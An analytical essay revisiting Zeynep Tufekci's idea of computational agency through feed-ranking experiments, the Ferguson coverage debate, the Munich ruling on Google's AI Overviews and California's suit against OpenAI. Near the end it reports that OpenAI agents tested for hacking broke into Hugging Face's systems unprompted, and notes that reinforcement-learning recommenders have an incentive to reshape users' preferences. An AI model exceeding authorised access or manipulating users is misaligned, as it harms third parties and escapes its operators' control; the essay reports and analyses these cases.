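In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, published in *Nature*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to X's ranked feed or its chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one made them 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. The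 switch did not detectably change their party loyalties or their hostility to the other side.

Switching the ranking off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that the ranked feed showed more conservative activists and fewer traditional news outlets, and that users began to follow some of those activists. Users still saw the activists they had followed after going back to a chronological feed.

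This matters for the 2020 study, which only switched ranking off. Most participants had presumably had ranked feeds for years, and if those feeds had already shaped their opinions or whom they followed, three months without ranking might not have undone that. Guess and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence that switching to a chronological feed would not quickly calm people down, but much weaker evidence that ranking never affected them. Still, X in 2023 was a different platform with a different ranking formula, and people who had chosen a chronological feed there may be unusual.

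Twitter's feed ranking already favored the right before the platform became X. Twitter had kept nearly two million daily users on chronological feeds for years as a comparison group, and *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) reports that ranking amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left in six of the seven countries studied. Other effects of ranking may be less stable. In the simulations in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), a chronological feed usually lowers engagement but raises it in about a third of the months.

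### Whether a story reaches the national agenda

In her largest claim about Ferguson, Tufekci suggests that without Twitter's chronological feed, the protests might never have reached the national agenda. None of these experiments could have detected an effect on the country as a whole, however many people took part.

An experiment on individuals compares people with a ranked feed and people without one, in the same country at the same time. Both groups hear about a protest if it gets onto the evening news, and neither does if ranking keeps it off the news, so the difference between them is zero either way. Changing the feeds of 20,000 people also does almost nothing to a story's total circulation when some 200 million Americans use the site, and the friends whose posts fill a chronological feed are still reacting to what their own ranked feeds showed them. The voting experiments suggest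 how much such comparisons can miss. In 2010 most of the estimated effect came through friends, and Bond and colleagues found this only because they looked for effects on friends.

To measure an effect on the news agenda, a platform would have to randomise stories instead of readers. It would hold back posts about some protests from all users, then compare which protests journalists covered. This would require a large number of comparable protests and would suppress real news.

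The remaining evidence comes from comparing cases. Tufekci writes that the national media began to cover Ferguson after three million tweets. But Zuckerman cites a Pew analysis which found that cable news took up the story on 11 August, two days before she noticed the gap. Twitter was still ahead, with more than 140,000 posts mentioning Ferguson on the day of the shooting. In 2012, television led Twitter in covering the death of Trayvon Martin, a black teenager killed in Florida by George Zimmerman, a neighbourhood watch volunteer. A lawyer for Martin's parents ran a publicity campaign, national television followed, and interest on Twitter surged afterwards. Brown's death needed no such campaign, which suggests that Twitter sped up the coverage. But Twitter had also grown since 2012, and the police in Ferguson used armoured vehicles, which reporters could film. Martin's case shows that a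 story could reach the national news without starting on Twitter, though it took a skilled lawyer to get it there.

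## Whether responsibility lies with the software or its makers

To explain why the Ferguson posts went missing, Tufekci wrote that "Facebook's algorithm had 'decided' that such stories did not meet its criteria" for relevance (p. 213), which she attributed to the software's computational agency. The quotation marks around "decided" suggest that she knew the word was awkward. Critics think the more serious problem is that such language lets a company blame its software. Most of them were responding to a wider literature on powerful algorithms rather than to Tufekci in particular.

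### The people behind the algorithm

The anthropologist Nick Seaver studied engineers at a music recommendation company. One of them, whom Seaver calls Brad, worked on software that turns any song into an endless playlist of similar ones. Brad tested each change by listening to the playlists it produced. If they sounded good to him, he asked a teammate to listen, then the rest of the team and their manager, then everyone at the company, then a small group of users. A bad reaction at any stage could send the change back. Seaver concludes that what people call an algorithmic decision is a large number of human decisions about which data to use, how many errors to tolerate and what a good recommendation is.

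Seaver expects the objection that machine-learning software programs itself, and answers it with the example of Google Photos. In 2015 the software labelled a picture of the programmer Jacky Alciné and a friend, both African American, as gorillas. Alciné complained on Twitter, and a Google manager replied within hours. By the next day Google's engineers had removed the label by stopping the software from labelling most non-human primates. Nobody can explain why the software behaved differently a day later without mentioning the people who changed it.

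In 2017, Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio made the stronger claim that the behaviour of such software is "in the control of the humans that design them", as quoted in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*. They call the failure to see this "sociotechnical blindness", the belief that AI systems came to be the way they are without human intervention.

The critics are right that somebody can nearly always change the software or switch it off, but people correct only what they notice. Brad could hear a song that didn't belong, and Alciné could see the label on his own photo. In Tufekci's hiring example, neither the company nor the rejected applicant has any sign that something went wrong. Johnson and Verdicchio's claim seems true if control means that the company could stop using the system tomorrow, but doubtful if it means that the company knows what there is to fix.

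In *Taming the Golem*, Tene and Polonetsky (2017) object to treating every algorithm as a black box full of bias. They accept that people build their values into software, but they distinguish "policy-directed" algorithms, which a company designs to promote an agenda, from "policy-neutral" ones, which have no such agenda but may still give unfair results. Their example of the second kind is Amazon's decision not to offer same-day delivery in some poor neighbourhoods, which was based on calculations about logistics and expected demand. Amazon later chose to offer it there anyway. Tene and Polonetsky want companies to disclose any agenda they build in, without having to publish source code, and they warn that blaming the technology overlooks its ability to expose previously hidden discrimination.

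Tene and Polonetsky's distinction between neutral and policy-directed algorithms matches how people reacted in 2014, when a deliberate change to the feed caused an outcry and the everyday ranking did not, though Meyer would call that reaction the A/B illusion. The distinction is less helpful with Ferguson. Facebook had no policy on the protests, but it did have a policy of ranking posts by engagement, which it chose because engagement sells advertising. Tene and Polonetsky write that a service which optimises for financial motives without telling users may break federal disclosure standards. If that description covers engagement ranking, most commercial feeds are not really neutral, and if it doesn't, the neutral category includes Ferguson, the case that worried Tufekci most.

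### Agency without an excuse

Tufekci agrees with her critics that responsibility lies with people. "We cannot outsource our responsibilities to machines," she said in the 2016 TED talk, and artificial intelligence does not provide a "Get out of ethics free" card. She used the data scientist Fred Benenson's term "math-washing" for pretending that it does. Yet earlier in the talk she had said of the Ferguson posts that "the machine made this decision for us", and compared machine learning to training a puppy-like creature that people don't really understand or control.

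The puppy comparison shows how makers can be responsible for software they don't fully control. A dog's owner is responsible for the dog without controlling everything it does, and someone with an unpredictable dog ought to take more care.

*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, by Alan Chan and colleagues, also defends, at more length, the view that software can have agency while its makers remain responsible. Chan and colleagues use the word "agency" to counter the view that developers have full control. Employers can be liable for harm done by people they hired carelessly, even though those employees make their own decisions. Software makers bear a larger share of the responsibility than employers do, because an employee can also be sued or fired, while a program has no money to pay damages and no career to lose. Chan and colleagues add that people who think software cannot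 have agency will not notice when they are handing over their own.

There is a little evidence that talk of software's agency need not excuse companies. Chan and colleagues cite a survey by Sullivan and Fosso Wamba, whose respondents mostly did not regard AI robots as moral agents and held developers responsible. But the robots were fictional and the respondents had no money at stake, so a company being sued may see the question differently.

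Chan and colleagues list four features that give a system more agency, especially in combination, rather than asking whether it is an agent. The features are the degree to which a system can reach a goal without being told how (underspecification), affects the world without a human in between (directness of impact), acts as if designed to achieve a particular measurable objective (goal-directedness), and makes decisions that depend on one another over time (long-term planning). Chan and colleagues give no scores, so the ratings below are rough.

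| Feature | A news feed in 2014 | An AI agent in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | Medium: engineers choose the signals and the target, and the software works out the order of the posts | High: a user may describe a task in one sentence, and the agent chooses the steps and the tools |
| Directness of impact | High: nobody checks a feed before the user sees it | High, unless a person has to approve each step |
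| Goal-directedness | High: it ranks posts by predicted engagement | High, though its goal may not be quite what the user had in mind |
| Long-term planning | Low: it mostly scores whatever posts are available at one visit | High: each step depends on the results of earlier ones |

The 2014 feed therefore has some agency, but it is limited because all the feed can do is order posts. Tufekci's term fits an AI agent much better than it fits the software she was writing about. Feeds have also become more agentic. By 2019, Meta and YouTube were using recommendation systems trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards software for results over time. Such a system has an incentive to change what users want if that makes them easier to keep on the site.

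### Google's AI Overviews in Munich

In 2026, a German court had to decide whether a company is responsible for what its software writes. Google generates summaries called AI Overviews and shows them with its search results. In January, people who searched for a Munich publisher with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested, got an overview that began with "Yes". It described the publisher as known for dubious business practices, listed the features of the supposed scam and gave advice on what to do. It also associated the publisher with companies that, on the evidence before the court, had no connection to it. None of the pages Google linked to made that connection, and the first one listed was a law firm's warning about someone else.

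In LG München I (2026), decided on 28 May, the court ordered Google to stop making most of these claims about the publisher and a subsidiary, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. Google had argued that it was only showing other people's information, and so was liable only if it ignored notice of an obvious violation, which is roughly the rule for ordinary search results. The court replied that the overview was Google's own statement, since it drew conclusions found in none of the sources, and only Google had any influence over the algorithms.

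Google's lack of intent made no difference, because the order rests on a German legal rule that applies to *Störer*, people who cause or threaten an infringement, whether or not they are at fault. Claims for damages normally require intent or negligence, but the publishers sought only an injunction.

The court counted even the software's unpredictability against Google. Google argued that the publishers no longer had anything to fear because machine learning had since changed the overview, but the court answered that nobody could rule out the algorithms producing the same claims again. The court also recognized a problem Tufekci had described in 2015, that of errors for which nobody is held responsible. The publishers could not sue the linked websites, which had never made these claims, so if Google were liable only for obvious violations, they might have had nobody to sue.

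On free speech, however, the judges did distinguish between the company and the software. They gave Google's right to express opinions less weight because this opinion was generated by an AI rather than a conviction any person had reached. They therefore treated the statement as Google's own for liability, but hardly did so when deciding how much protection it deserved. This is probably defensible, though it seems inconsistent, because a false accusation does the same damage whether or not the speaker believes it, while freedom of opinion exists mainly for people who have something they want to say.

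The court observed that an overview channels the answer through a system that users cannot see, which is close to Tufekci's complaint about the news feed. But it distinguished this from showing links, in whatever order, so the ruling does not cover gatekeepers in general. A company that only ranks what other people wrote, as Facebook did in 2014, would probably be protected.

The law is also unsettled. Google said it would appeal, according to Security Management. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (2026) describes a "convergence" of German rulings, citing decisions from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm, though the Hamm decision can still be appealed to the Federal Court of Justice. But four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court declined to treat an AI summary as the search company's own text. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) explains that the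 court held that users understand such a summary as a digest of other people's websites. That case was about trademarks and unfair competition, not reputation, so the two rulings don't strictly contradict each other, but they disagree about what an ordinary user thinks an overview is.

### California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. KQED reported that nobody had told them to do this. California later sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the *Los Angeles Times* story *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*.

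California and the 15 states in a coalition led by Iowa hold the company responsible, not the agents. The Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026) says the AI model "gained unauthorized access" and faults OpenAI for having "unleashed" it without reasonable controls. The attorneys general evidently saw no conflict between describing software as acting and blaming the people who ran it.

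An argument from foreseeability depends much more on what OpenAI could have expected than on what it intended. California therefore has more to prove than the Munich publishers, who did not have to show that Google should have foreseen the error. As agents get better at finding methods their makers never thought of, those makers can more plausibly say that they could not have foreseen the method an agent used. American courts usually ask whether the general *kind* of harm was foreseeable, rather than the exact sequence of events. No court has ruled yet, but California seems to have a reasonable case on that test, since it is not very surprising that agents told to hack might hack the wrong target.

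### Whether disclosure would help

In the TED talk, Tufekci proposed auditing and "meaningful transparency" as the remedy. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026), by the law professors Cofone and Strandburg, is the fullest recent discussion of what that could achieve. A principal-agent problem arises when one party relies on another who has different interests and usually knows more, as a homeowner relies on a builder. Chan and colleagues apply the idea to people and their software. For Cofone and Strandburg, the unreliable agent is the company or public body that *uses* the software, and the principal is the public.

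Decision-makers usually defend secrecy by saying that disclosure would give away trade secrets or let people game the system. Cofone and Strandburg think both fears are often exaggerated and sometimes convenient. Gaming is a serious risk only if the software measures a loose proxy for what matters, and people can change what it measures easily enough to make it worthwhile, without becoming more deserving. An applicant might add fashionable words to a CV but can't change the program's objective or training data, so a company could disclose those even if no one could follow the model's calculations.

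They propose starting with error rates. If a system's mistakes are mostly in one direction, or affect one group much more than others, the company would have to justify the pattern or disclose more.

In Tufekci's hiring example, this test would probably find nothing, because the mistakes affect women and men equally and the company never learns how the people it rejected would have done. Disclosing the objective and the training data would be more useful. An outsider who learned that the program studied social media posts and favoured people likely to stay would have an obvious reason to ask about health.

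A news feed presents a different difficulty, because there is no right answer to what it should show and so no error rate to measure. Facebook could still have published how many posts about Ferguson its users wrote each day and how often it showed them, with the same figures for the Ice Bucket Challenge. These figures would have settled much of the argument about what ranking did, though not the question of what the feed *ought* to show.

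Disclosure also matters less where liability is strict. The Munich judges never learned why Google's software had linked the publisher to those companies, and didn't need to, because they could compare the overview with its sources. But the publisher knew it had been wronged, since anyone could search for it and see the overview. A rejected job applicant doesn't know, so a right to sue is not much use. Disclosure is most useful in such cases, provided that it goes to an auditor or regulator with the time to study it.

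### The article's influence and Tufekci's later view

It is hard to show that Tufekci's article caused much of this later debate. Tene and Polonetsky quote it in a footnote as an early complaint about Facebook's editorial influence, and Saurwein and Spencer-Smith cite it in their study of algorithmic harms. Chan and colleagues sound more like Tufekci than either of these papers does, but they trace their idea of agency to principal-agent theory and AI research. The Munich judges reasoned from earlier German rulings on search engines and autocomplete. Both arguments resemble Tufekci's, but that may only mean that several people saw the same problem in similar software.

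Tufekci's worries have shifted. In the abstract of *Are We Having the Wrong Nightmares About AI?*, her invited talk at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in December 2025, she argues that both optimists and pessimists pay too much attention to superintelligence. What she calls "Artificial Good-Enough Intelligence" can cause chaos long before then by making difficult things easy. Societies often use difficulty as proof. A careful, personal cover letter, for instance, used to show that the applicant had spent time on it. Tufekci thinks AI can already blur such evidence of effort, accuracy, sincerity and even humanity. She compares AI to the printing press, which few people would now wish away but which, in her account, led to exceptionally deadly religious wars. She gave a lecture with the same title in Britain in June 2026, according to Fulbright UK (2026).

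In 2015 Tufekci worried about powerful gatekeepers, but the danger here is that gatekeepers lose the signals they relied on. This makes it harder to assign responsibility. If a thousand applicants send a recruiter flawless letters written by AI, no company has chosen that outcome, and suing the software's maker would not restore the information the letters used to provide.

The newer argument does not replace the older one. Tufekci's research group, the AI and Society Lab at Princeton, concedes that many of the risks of powerful AI deserve attention, but emphasizes the social havoc that could come first. The break-in at Hugging Face happened seven months after the NeurIPS talk and had little to do with easy imitation or lost signals. OpenAI's agents pursued a goal by means nobody had specified, which is much closer to what Tufekci called computational agency in 2015.
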